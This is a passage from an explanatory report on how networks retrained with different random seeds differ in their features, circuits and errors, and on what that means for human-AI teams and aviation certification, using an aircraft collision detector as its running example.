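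$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R') = \frac{\lVert R'^\top R\rVert_F^2}{\lVert R^\top R\rVert_F\,\lVert R'^\top R'\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if the two arrangements differ only by rotation, reflection and overall scale, so the order of the neurons has no effect. Another measure finds each picture's ten nearest neighbours in both networks and calculates how far the two sets overlap.

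Networks with similar internal representations can still give different answers. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, compared image networks of several designs, all trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to a picture. On ImageNet, more resistant networks had more similar last hidden layers, but their answers agreed less often. By most measures, the layers were slightly more similar on pictures where the answers differed than on pictures where the answers agreed. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final layer, which turns the internal representation into an answer. Retraining only that layer made the networks agree more often.

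A reported feature can depend on the seed of the network under study. It can also depend on the seed of the tool that extracts the features, because the most widely used tool is itself a neural network with random starting weights.

### Sparse autoencoders and their own seeds

That tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity of the first into many features, few of them active at once. If $h$ is the activity of one layer for one input, a common version computes

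$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to bring the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to $h$. Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. The number of features is called the width. Researchers then name a feature by reading the inputs that activate it most.

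Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same language model and the same data, changing only the autoencoder's seed. For Pythia with 160 million weights, 42% of the features had a match in the other autoencoder. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features looked meaningful, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its nearest counterpart in another run was unrelated.

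Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature comes back. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with the same data in the same order. For feature $i$ of one autoencoder, with direction $e_i$, they estimated the probability of reappearance from the other $N=95$:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(e_i, e_j^{(s)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big].$$

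A feature counted as stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the 95 other runs, and unstable if it had a match in at most 5% of them (no more than four runs). About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs.

As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises activity instead of keeping a fixed number of features, had only 0.3% unstable features, but it captured 83% of the variation in the layer's activity, compared with 89% for the fixed-number type at a similar number of active features. They also made a more stable autoencoder by pooling the features of several runs and keeping those that recurred most often. After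 brief further training, it reconstructed the activity almost as well as the ordinary version.

Unstable features were active less often and mattered less on average. Removing them changed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions only slightly, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for their lower activity. Descriptions of unstable features more often mentioned word fragments, while stable features more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. As with accuracy, an effect that is small on average can still be large in rare conditions.

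As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the resulting features could still score highly for accuracy, but the share of stable features fell sharply. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network has learned, and recurrence is a useful second test.

### How a subspace can recur when its features do not

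An unstable feature may be one of many equally good ways to describe something that every run finds. Suppose one layer of the detector represents an aircraft's direction of flight across the picture as a point on a circle, in a plane within the layer's larger space. An autoencoder's feature strengths can't be negative, so it needs at least three features to cover the whole plane. Autoencoder 1 places its features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and autoencoder 2 places its features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The table shows how each autoencoder reconstructs three directions of flight, with every active feature at strength 1.

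| Direction of flight | Active in autoencoder 1 | Active in autoencoder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (right) | 0° | 60° and 300° |
| 60° (up and right) | 0° and 120° | 60° |
| 180° (left) | 120° and 240° | 180° |

Both autoencoders reconstruct every direction exactly, and if aircraft fly in all directions equally often, neither is better. But the closest features between the two are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none match. An engineer using autoencoder 2 would report that the detector has a feature for aircraft flying left, while an engineer using autoencoder 1 would find no such feature in the same detector.

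The plane itself is the same in both. If the two columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the plane, the matrix $UU^\top$ projects any point onto it. Rotating the directions within the plane by a rotation matrix $Q$ gives

$$(UQ)(UQ)^\top = UQQ^\top U^\top = UU^\top,$$

because $QQ^\top$ is the identity. The individual directions change and the projection does not.

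Gerasimov and colleagues tested this mechanism on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the features lay in a single plane, and these reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in almost every run. In GPT-2, the unstable features from one run spanned a region that also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run did nearly as well in another.

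The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the plane example might suggest. The region's effective dimension was about 60% of the whole space's, and even a random region of that size would capture about 60% of any direction's squared length. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their results don't prove every unstable feature arises this way.

### Whether there is a correct list of features

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not a list of the features the network really uses. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that such a list may exist. They prove that if a model's activity is a sparse combination of fixed directions, and the inputs are varied enough, no other equally economical set of directions describes it exactly. An autoencoder too narrow to hold all these directions should recover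 the most common ones and use its remaining features for mixtures.

They tested the theory on two models that turn text into lists of numbers. For one of them, Google's gemini-embedding-2, they also trained a second autoencoder with a different seed at each of three widths. The table compares their results with those of the other two studies.

| Source | Model under study | Width | Features with a match in another run |
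|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | gemini-embedding-2 | 512 | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | gemini-embedding-2 | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | gemini-embedding-2 | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia, 160 million weights | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | about 131,000 | 30% |

The studies used different models and matching rules, and Paulo and Belrose's rule was the strictest. Even within Peng and colleagues' results, width may not explain the whole drop. Their widest autoencoder kept $k = 64$ features active, while the two narrower ones kept 32, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that a higher $k$ makes more features unstable. The widest autoencoder also trained for the same number of steps as the others, so each of its features got less training.

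The share of matching features fell as the width grew, but their number rose from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. Peng and colleagues also found that about 70% of the features at width 4,096 had a match in every wider autoencoder they trained, and that at larger widths, common features were more likely to persist than rare ones. These results support their theory for common features, but don't show that the unmatched half at width 32,768 would become stable in a still wider autoencoder. Their proof also assumes a kind of sparse structure whose existence is disputed.

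For the detector, engineers could be reasonably confident in a feature that responds to wings in general. They would need to check a feature for one unusual type of glider with several autoencoder seeds before drawing any conclusions about network A, let alone its successor.

### Two ways to add on a clock

All these autoencoder comparisons kept the model under study fixed. Researchers often use modular addition, a task known from research on grokking, to test whether separately trained models learn the same algorithm. The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 58 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 59.

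Many trained networks place the numbers around a circle, so that $a$ becomes the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$. Here $w = 2\pi m/59$, and the whole number $m$, called the frequency, determines how many times the sequence from 0 to 58 winds around the circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two ways to continue:

- In the Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, the network multiplies the coordinates to add the two angles. It then gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest for the correct one.
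- In the Pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points. The midpoint lies inside the circle, and its direction reveals the sum. The score is $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\cos(w(a+b-c))$.

The extra factor makes the Pizza algorithm unreliable when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, so every answer scores zero. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. Zhong and colleagues found that a Pizza network's accuracy fell from 100% to 32.8% when they kept only one circle, and to 91.4% when they kept three.

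The algorithm a network learned depended mainly on its width and on how much it could use attention. Of the one-layer networks that reached 100% accuracy on held-out sums, only 34% arranged the numbers in clear circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves. Width and attention also varied between these runs, so the 34% does not measure the effect of the seed alone.

Two later papers dispute that these are different algorithms. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped all neurons that respond to the same frequency and studied the shape formed by their joint activity. Across hundreds of networks, those that supposedly used the Clock formed almost the same disc as those that used the Pizza. So did the example Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock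 is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. A fourth design, which receives the two numbers side by side, formed a torus (the surface of a ring), of which the disc is a flattened projection.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes the method the networks share as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each group of neurons in a trained network similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the groups together single out one. The number of groups grows only with the logarithm of the modulus (59 in Zhong and colleagues' task). The general method recurs across seeds and designs, but the frequencies can differ between runs.

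The dispute is partly about how much detail a description should include. When Zhong and colleagues' two example networks were reduced to a single circle, the Pizza network failed completely at certain differences between $a$ and $b$, but the Clock network did not. An engineer who wants to know how a network fails needs that detail, even if both networks follow the same general method.

Networks can also appear to differ because researchers analyzed them differently. McCracken and colleagues recount that one group explained how networks combine permutations (reorderings of a list), and another group found a different mechanism in networks trained under identical conditions. Engineers should apply the same analysis to both networks before concluding that a circuit failed to recur.

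### Attention heads across seeds and checkpoints

Language models are harder to analyse completely, so researchers compare their parts. One such part is the attention head, and each layer has several that determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. A head's attention pattern for a given text is a table showing how strongly each token draws on each earlier one, and its rows and columns are the same in every model.

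In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads across seeds in 26 model designs, with 50 runs of each small model and five of each larger one. For every head in one run, they found the head in the same layer of another run with the most similar attention patterns over 100 texts, then averaged this best similarity over all the other runs. In an eight-layer model, the average was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. The dip in the middle layers was larger in deeper models and with longer texts. Weight decay made heads more similar across runs. The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, varied much less than the heads.

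A score of 0.70 measures how similar the matched heads are, not the share of heads that recur. Attention values are never negative, so even unrelated heads have some similarity, and choosing the best of eight candidates raises the score further. Bali and colleagues also found that heads within the first and last layers resemble one another, which makes a good match easy to find, so the high scores in those layers are weaker evidence of recurrence than they seem. In the deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to be more influential, so engineers can't dismiss them as unused.

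Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it would mean for two models to have "the same" circuit. The parts might perform the same function, sit in the same position, appear at the same time in training, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight space. A circuit can recur in some of these respects but not others.

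Trott compared the function, timing and position of attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia. Such heads appeared with every seed, usually around step 1,000 of 143,000. The training step alone explained 95% of the variation in how strongly the best head in each model attended to the previous token. The heads' positions varied considerably more. This is a favourable case for recurrence because the function is simple and useful to any language model. Trott also examined only the attention patterns, without testing how the heads affect the model's predictions.

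*PolyPythias* found that Pythia models with different seeds also agreed most in their answers near step 1,000. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar pattern in models' next-token probabilities. Models with different seeds quickly become more alike, then diverge sharply, then slowly converge again. The smaller models never converge again, and predictions for common words converge more reliably than those for rare ones. Models can therefore drift apart later in training even though some heads appear early with every seed.

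The large-scale organisation of a model may recur even when details differ. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how the parts of a small language model respond to different kinds of token during training. The overall shape of the map was very similar across four seeds. The largest differences appeared after the kinds of token had begun to separate.

### What a safety case can carry over

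A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose the safety case for the detector contains four findings about network A:

1. Some part of the network responds to wings.
2. That part consists of certain neurons in the sixth layer.
3. Switching it off lowers the average confidence for gliders from 0.8 to 0.3.
4. No feature responds to clouds.

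After retraining, the engineers can reasonably expect the first finding to hold, because simple and common functions recur most often. They still have to confirm it, but this should take much less work than the original discovery because they know what to look for and how to test for it. The list of neurons is useless for the new network, and the layer is at best a hint about where to start.

Klabunde and colleagues' networks had similar internal representations but gave different answers, so finding the same feature in a second network doesn't show that its decisions depend on that feature to the same degree. Teams have to switch the feature off in the second network too and measure the effect.

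If the claim about clouds came from one autoencoder, it was weak even for network A, because an autoencoder trained with another seed might have produced a cloud feature from the same activity. The engineers could make the claim more credible by training several autoencoders, or by testing whether any combination of neurons indicates the presence of a cloud. They would then need to do the same for network B.

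As with explanations of single decisions, a claim about the task itself needs support from several runs. Bali and colleagues argue that a circuit found in one model trained on data about a disease should not count as an account of the disease until it has recurred across several seeds.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from language models and small arithmetic networks, so the detector's engineers can't assume the percentages apply to their own network. They would have to train several detectors and measure what recurs. Rare conditions such as a low sun deserve the most attention, because rare features were among the least likely to recur.

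## What a retrained component does to a team of people and machines

Engineers can compare the features and circuits of two detectors, but a pilot knows the detector only from flying with it. Over months, the pilot forms a mental model of when it is right and when it fails. A pilot who has noticed that it detects gliders late against cloud will look out more carefully near clouds and rely more on the display elsewhere. Machines that act instead of advising also need to share conventions with their teammates, such as which way each turns when two aircraft meet head-on. If the system explains its alerts, the pilot may use the explanations to decide when to overrule it. Retraining can change a system's errors, conventions and explanations while the display looks the same.

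The pilot has to learn the detector's weaknesses from experience because they are hard to guess. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, argue that trained models fail differently from people because the models learn which outputs are statistically likely, not why an answer is true. They describe a question about a surgeon who can't operate on a boy. The question stated that the surgeon was the boy's father, but a language model answered that the surgeon was his mother, which is the right answer to a well-known riddle with similar wording. Few people who read the question carefully would expect that mistake.

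### Fewer errors but a worse team

Suppose the detector makes 10,000 decisions about whether an aircraft is present, and all of them reach the pilot. The old version gets 500 wrong. After retraining, the detector gets 480 wrong on the same 10,000 cases, so its accuracy rises from 95% to 95.2%. However, 300 decisions have changed, a churn of 3%.

With only two possible answers, each changed decision either corrects an old error or creates a new one. If $c$ is the number of corrected errors and $n$ the number of new ones, then

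$$c + n = 300, \qquad c - n = 20, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = 160, \quad n = 140.$$

The effect on the team depends on which errors the pilot catches. Suppose the pilot catches a share $r$ of the old errors and a share $s$ of the new ones. The number that nobody catches is

$$500(1-r) \;\text{ before the update and }\; 340(1-r) + 140(1-s) \;\text{ after it.}$$

A pilot who knows the old version well might catch 80% of its errors, leaving 100 uncaught. If all 140 new errors occur where the pilot has learned to trust the detector, the pilot may catch none of them. Together with the 68 uncaught errors that both versions make, the team then makes $68 + 140 = 208$ errors, more than twice as many as before, although the detector itself makes 20 fewer.

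If $s$ is zero, the update harms the team whenever the pilot used to catch more than 12.5% of the old errors. A team whose new pilot catches none benefits slightly, because its errors fall from 500 to 480. The update therefore does the most harm to teams whose pilots knew the old version best. If the experienced pilot could also catch 80% of the new errors, the team would make only 96 errors, so the update's effect depends largely on how quickly pilots learn where the new version fails.

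### Backward compatibility

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, applied this idea to people's expectations of a trained model. They published a shorter account of the same research as *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. If $h_1$ is the old model and $h_2$ the new one, the compatibility score is

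$$C(h_1,h_2) = \frac{\text{number of cases that both models get right}}{\text{number of cases that } h_1 \text{ gets right}}.$$

In the detector example, the old version is right 9,500 times and the new version gets 140 of these wrong, so the score is $9{,}360/9{,}500$, or 98.5%. Unlike churn, the score does not change when the new version corrects an old error. It also counts all new errors equally. Bansal and colleagues therefore define a second kind of compatibility, which an update meets if the new model is right in every case where the old one was right and the user trusted it. A new error near clouds, where the pilot looks out anyway, would not violate this condition.

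To test whether compatibility matters, Bansal and colleagues built an online game in which people inspect objects on an assembly line with an AI adviser called Marvin. For each object, Marvin recommends the label "defective" or "not defective". The player can accept the label, which gains 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong, or ask for a perfect calculation, which earns nothing. Marvin is right 80% of the time at first, so a player who always accepts also earns nothing on average. Players can make money only by learning when Marvin fails, for example on blue squares. The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so nobody could learn to judge the objects without Marvin.

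Each game had 150 objects, and halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. One group got a compatible update, after which Marvin failed only on some of the objects it had failed on before, such as small blue squares instead of all blue squares. Another group got an incompatible update, after which Marvin failed on some objects it had previously got right. Teams with the compatible update earned more than teams with no update. Teams with the incompatible update earned less than teams with no update, even though Marvin had become more accurate, because the players had to relearn when to trust it.

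The game shows that this can happen, but its conditions differ from those in a cockpit. Players found out after every object whether Marvin had been right, whereas a pilot may never learn about an aircraft that neither the detector nor anyone on board saw. Suppose a new version misses 20% of gliders in a low sun, and the pilot encounters one glider a week in those conditions. After ten weeks, there is still an 11% chance that the detector has not missed any, so even a pilot who notices every miss could be unaware of the change. Marvin's errors also followed simple rules, which a neural network's errors are unlikely to do. In the longer paper, Bansal and colleagues found that people learn an adviser's weaknesses more easily when those weaknesses depend on few features and are not random.

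The researchers chose Marvin's errors themselves, so they also measured how compatible real updates are. They trained a model on 200 examples and then a new one on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 repetitions. The table gives each model's area under the ROC curve, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing).

| Type of model | Prediction | Old model | New model | Compatibility |
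|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Will a convict reoffend? | 0.68 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Logistic regression | Will a borrower default? | 0.72 | 0.77 | 66% |
| Logistic regression | Will a patient die in hospital? | 0.68 | 0.77 | 40% |
| Neural network | Will a convict reoffend? | 0.59 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Neural network | Will a borrower default? | 0.70 | 0.80 | 63% |
| Neural network | Will a patient die in hospital? | 0.71 | 0.84 | 76% |

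The score of 40% is hard to interpret. If the new model mislabels 60% of the cases the old one labelled correctly, it can be at least as accurate overall only if the old one was right at most 62.5% of the time. The area under the curve measures how well a model ranks cases, not how many it labels correctly, so the new model may have ranked patients better but mislabelled more of them.

These figures also don't measure the effect of starting weights. Logistic regression has a convex loss, so its low scores must come mostly from the change in training data. For the neural networks, Bansal and colleagues did not separate the effect of the new data from that of the new random draw.

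Ordinary training ignores the old model, so Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for new errors. If $L$ is the usual loss, they train the new model to reduce

$$L(x, y, h_2) + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[h_1(x) = y]\,L(x, y, h_2).$$

The second term applies only to examples that the old model got right, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With a moderate weight, logistic regression models became more compatible with little loss of performance, but high compatibility could reduce performance more. The researchers also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, but this preserves the old model's mistakes.

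A later study, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), adapted the penalty to each user. In one test, each "user" was a category of people in a data set. The best version for each category improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 60.5% for wives but only 3.9% for people living outside a family. Because these results come from a data set, they don't show how much a person would benefit. Personalised updates would also be awkward in an aircraft that several pilots share, since the pilots may have learned to trust the detector in different situations.

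### Self-play and cross-play

Conventions become more important when the machine acts as a partner. Researchers often train such partners by self-play, in which a program plays a cooperative game with copies of itself and learns from the shared score. To find out how well the resulting agents work with others, they pair agents from separate training runs, which they call cross-play. If $J(\pi_i,\pi_j)$ is the average score when agents $i$ and $j$ play together, and there are $S$ agents, then

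$$\text{self-play} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_i J(\pi_i,\pi_i), \qquad \text{cross-play} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} J(\pi_i,\pi_j).$$

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains the difference with a game of ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without communicating, and both get one point if they choose the same one. Agents that train together settle on one lever and always score 1. Agents from separate runs may have settled on different levers, so they score 0.1 on average when paired. Every run trains equally well, and the random seed determines which lever the agents choose.

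The levers are interchangeable, like the neurons in a layer, but swapping one lever for another has worse consequences because it changes what the partner has to do.

Hu and colleagues then studied Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give limited hints. The players share a score of up to 25. Agents trained by self-play develop private codes. One agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner understood "play your second card".

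Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents by self-play, with three seeds for each of four network architectures. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other. The architectures differed too, so the seed alone doesn't account for the whole gap. But they report that each agent failed with every other one, including those with the same architecture.

Their remedy, other-play, stops agents from agreeing on an arbitrary code. The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so other-play relabels them at random and independently for each player during training, which breaks any code that relies on a particular colour. In a version of the lever game where one lever gives a reward of only 0.9, other-play agents all choose that lever because it is the only one they can identify without a prior agreement.

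*Off-Belief Learning*, a 2021 paper, tested another method, which uses no conventions at its first level. For each method, it trained ten agents to play three-player Hanabi, changing only the seed between them. The table compares its results with those of Hu and colleagues.

| Training method | Difference between partners | Score with itself | Score with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, 12 agents | Architecture and seed | 23.97 | 2.52 |
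| Self-play, one agent chosen for its high cross-play score | Seed | 23.99 | 20.99 |
| Other-play, three players | Seed | 23.98 | 17.36 |
| Off-belief learning, three players | Seed | 20.52 | 20.41 |

Changing only the seed therefore lowered scores by anywhere from almost nothing to more than six points. Off-belief learning scored about three and a half points lower in self-play, but its score barely dropped with unfamiliar partners. That may be a good trade-off for a team whose members will be replaced.

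Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, examined whether agents that differ only in their seeds can fairly substitute for agents programmed by separate teams. They wrote 22 versions of other-play, varying details such as the learning rate schedule and the number of layers, and trained each with eight seeds to play the card game Yokai. After discarding the 11 versions that played poorly even with themselves, they found an average score of 4.89 between agents from the same version and 4.85 between agents from different versions, so in this game changing the seed alone caused about as much difficulty as changing both the seed and the program. Other-play is designed to prevent agents from developing arbitrary codes, so ordinary self-play might give a different result.

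An agent's cross-play score with other machines is a poor predictor of how well a person will do with it. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play Hanabi with two agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent from the second row of the table. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 with partners from other seeds. In 20 comparisons that used the same deck, the other-play agent did better in 15 and worse in three.

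### Training with partners from many seeds and checkpoints

Networks that differ in seed or stopping point can also be useful as varied training partners. Researchers have tested this mostly in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver as many soups as they can. The earlier study *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that agents trained without human data played very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a program that imitates human players.

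Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a method in two stages called fictitious co-play:

1. They train 32 agents by self-play, changing only the seed for the starting weights. From each run, they keep the untrained agent, a checkpoint from the point where it earns half its final reward, and the finished agent.
2. They freeze the weights of all 96 agents and train a new agent to work with whichever of them it meets.

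Partners trained from different seeds follow different conventions, such as passing on the left or the right, and partners saved at different checkpoints have different levels of skill. The new agent can't change its partners, so it has to adapt to them.

The new agent's team delivered far fewer soups when Strouse and colleagues left out the earlier checkpoints and trained the agent only with finished partners from the 32 seeds. Deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 when the agent played with a program that imitates people, and from 8.6 to 1.0 when it played with an untrained partner, which acts more or less at random. When the earlier checkpoints were included, also varying the partners' architecture brought no further improvement.

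In an online study, 114 people played with agents from several training methods. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent scored highest on average, and people preferred it as a partner. People often stood still, which a fully trained self-play agent rarely does, so agents that had trained only with fully trained partners were unprepared for it. One participant complained that some partners got stuck until the participant moved.

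### Partner populations in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have looked for better training partners than random seeds provide. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) uses a method called CoMeDi to train partners whose conventions work badly with one another, then trains an agent to cope with them all. In its user study, people followed several different conventions. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) introduced a standard test for Hanabi with programs that imitate human players, so researchers can compare methods without recruiting people each time.

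Training an agent with more varied partners doesn't always make it better at working with new ones. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues produced the most varied set of Overcooked partners in their comparison, but the agent that trained with them coordinated worse with new partners. The researchers found that partners were more useful if they helped the agent learn to infer what a teammate was doing.

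A method that works well on average can still fail completely with some partners. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to describe different styles of play and write a program for each. It then tested agents with scripted partners they had never met and recorded each agent's score with its worst partner. Agents trained by fictitious co-play scored 0 in Overcooked and in a task where two agents must meet at one of four equally good landmarks. Agents trained with the language model's programs averaged 31.2 in Overcooked, but the standard deviation over five runs was 44.6, so the result depended heavily on the run. CoMeDi averaged 11.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so a team that can train only one agent might reasonably prefer it.

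The most recent methods still use seeds and checkpoints. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained partners from several seeds, kept early, middle and late checkpoints, and also varied the kitchen layout. The seeds still produced different conventions. For example, from the same corner of one kitchen, some partners tended to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. In a study with 73 people and two kitchens the new agent had never trained in, teams with that agent scored higher than teams with any of five other kinds of agent, including fictitious co-play. Methods that trained in a single kitchen failed on 100 new layouts.

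Zhang and colleagues also found that the agent's internal activity indicated whether its partner came from an early or late checkpoint. The agent put an onion in the nearest pot when its partner was skilled, but with a less trained partner it used a different pot so that the team would finish at least one soup.

These experiments test how well partners work together when first paired. Retraining creates a different problem, because a person who has worked with one version keeps following its conventions after another replaces it. An agent that adapts to its partner might handle this change well, but the experiments don't test that. They apply more directly to the version of the aircraft system in which the detector feeds an autonomous flight computer. Engineers who develop the flight computer with one detector could make it depend on that detector's particular behavior, such as how steadily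 its confidence rises as an aircraft approaches. They could check for this dependence by testing the computer with detectors from several seeds and checkpoints.

### What explanations do for a team

An explanation might help a person relearn a changed partner more quickly. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested explanations in the game Minecraft, where a person and a machine partner built a house together. The partner collected and made materials, while the person did all the building and could also collect materials. The three conditions were no explanation, a short phrase about the partner's current decision, and a diagram of the decision tree it was following.

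In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded play and answered questions every two minutes. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand what the partner was doing, but only the decision tree significantly improved their ability to predict what the partner would do next.

In the second experiment, 30 people built the house with the partner while the researchers timed them. The 13 slower builders, whom Paleja and colleagues call novices, finished sooner with the short phrases than without an explanation, but they did not finish sooner with the decision tree. The 17 faster builders took longer when they had explanations, probably because reading took time and told them little they needed to know. People still rated the partner with the decision tree as more intelligent than the one without explanations, so their opinion of an explanation is a poor measure of its effect on the team.

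The groups were small, and the researchers divided participants into novices and experts after seeing how fast they built alone. The partner was also unusually easy to explain because it followed hand-designed trees with only four possible outcomes each, so the diagram described its decisions completely and correctly. A saliency map doesn't do this for a neural network, and it may change after retraining even when the network's answer stays the same. The researchers didn't retrain the partner during the experiments, so the results don't show whether explanations help people adjust to a new version.

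### Whether predictability can replace explanation

Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that users need to predict a system's behaviour more than they need to explain it. Soldiers have to know when a weapon will and won't work, but not why. Explanations are mainly useful to engineers who design the system or look for the cause of a fault. Wood compares working with AI to working with animals in combat, where people can predict an animal's behaviour without fully explaining it. He also warns that an explanation may make people underestimate how likely a system is to make mistakes.

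The Minecraft results partly support this view, since the experts did better without explanations. But the first experiment suggests the two are hard to separate, because people predicted the partner better when they could see its decision tree.

Retraining is a more serious difficulty because a pilot learns to predict the detector from experience with one set of weights. In the worked example, that experience still applies to 9,700 of the 10,000 decisions, but the pilot cannot tell which 300 have changed. A dog handler knows that they have to get used to a new dog, but a pilot may not realise that there is anything to learn after a software update because the display looks the same.

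Explanations of the old version don't solve this problem, because they describe weights that are no longer in use. Explanations of the new version could help, but the pilot would have to compare them in flight with memories of the old one. The engineers are in a much better position to compare the versions. They can run both on the same recorded flights, find the conditions in which the new one makes new errors, and use explanations to look for the cause. The pilot then needs only the result, for example that the new version is better near clouds but misses more gliders when the sun is low.

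Wood's view of what pilots need is therefore still correct, provided that somebody restores their ability to predict the detector after each retraining. A written warning may not be enough. Stadelmann and colleagues recommend that people and AI systems learn together in dedicated laboratories, with systems tailored to particular teams. For the detector, this could mean simulator sessions that include the new errors and give pilots the immediate feedback that Marvin's players had, which ordinary flights rarely provide.

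### Tracing an incident to retraining

All of these experiments with people used games, and none of the studies traces a real-world accident or near miss to a retrained network. Bansal and colleagues say that software updates to Tesla's Autopilot pose similar challenges, but they don't link any crash to an update.

Such a link would be hard to establish even if retraining had caused an incident. After a near miss with a glider, an investigator would have to run both the previous and installed versions of the detector on the camera's recording. If only the installed version failed to detect the glider, the update changed the result, but engineers would still need training runs with several seeds to separate the effect of the new training data from the effect of the seed.

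The investigator would also have to establish what the pilot expected. If the old detector had reliably found gliders in that light, the pilot may have spent less time looking out of the window. The weights and the recording contain no evidence of this, so the investigator would have to rely on the pilot's account or records of where the pilot was looking.

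## What certification asks about training and its repeatability

Before pilots can use the detector, its manufacturer has to convince an aviation authority that it is safe enough. That authority is the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. Both recognise standards written by industry associations as an accepted way to show compliance, but neither dictates exactly how to build a system.

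### Why trained weights fit software standards badly

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, from 2011. It requires engineers to trace every requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of that code and the test results. Every line of code must also serve some requirement.

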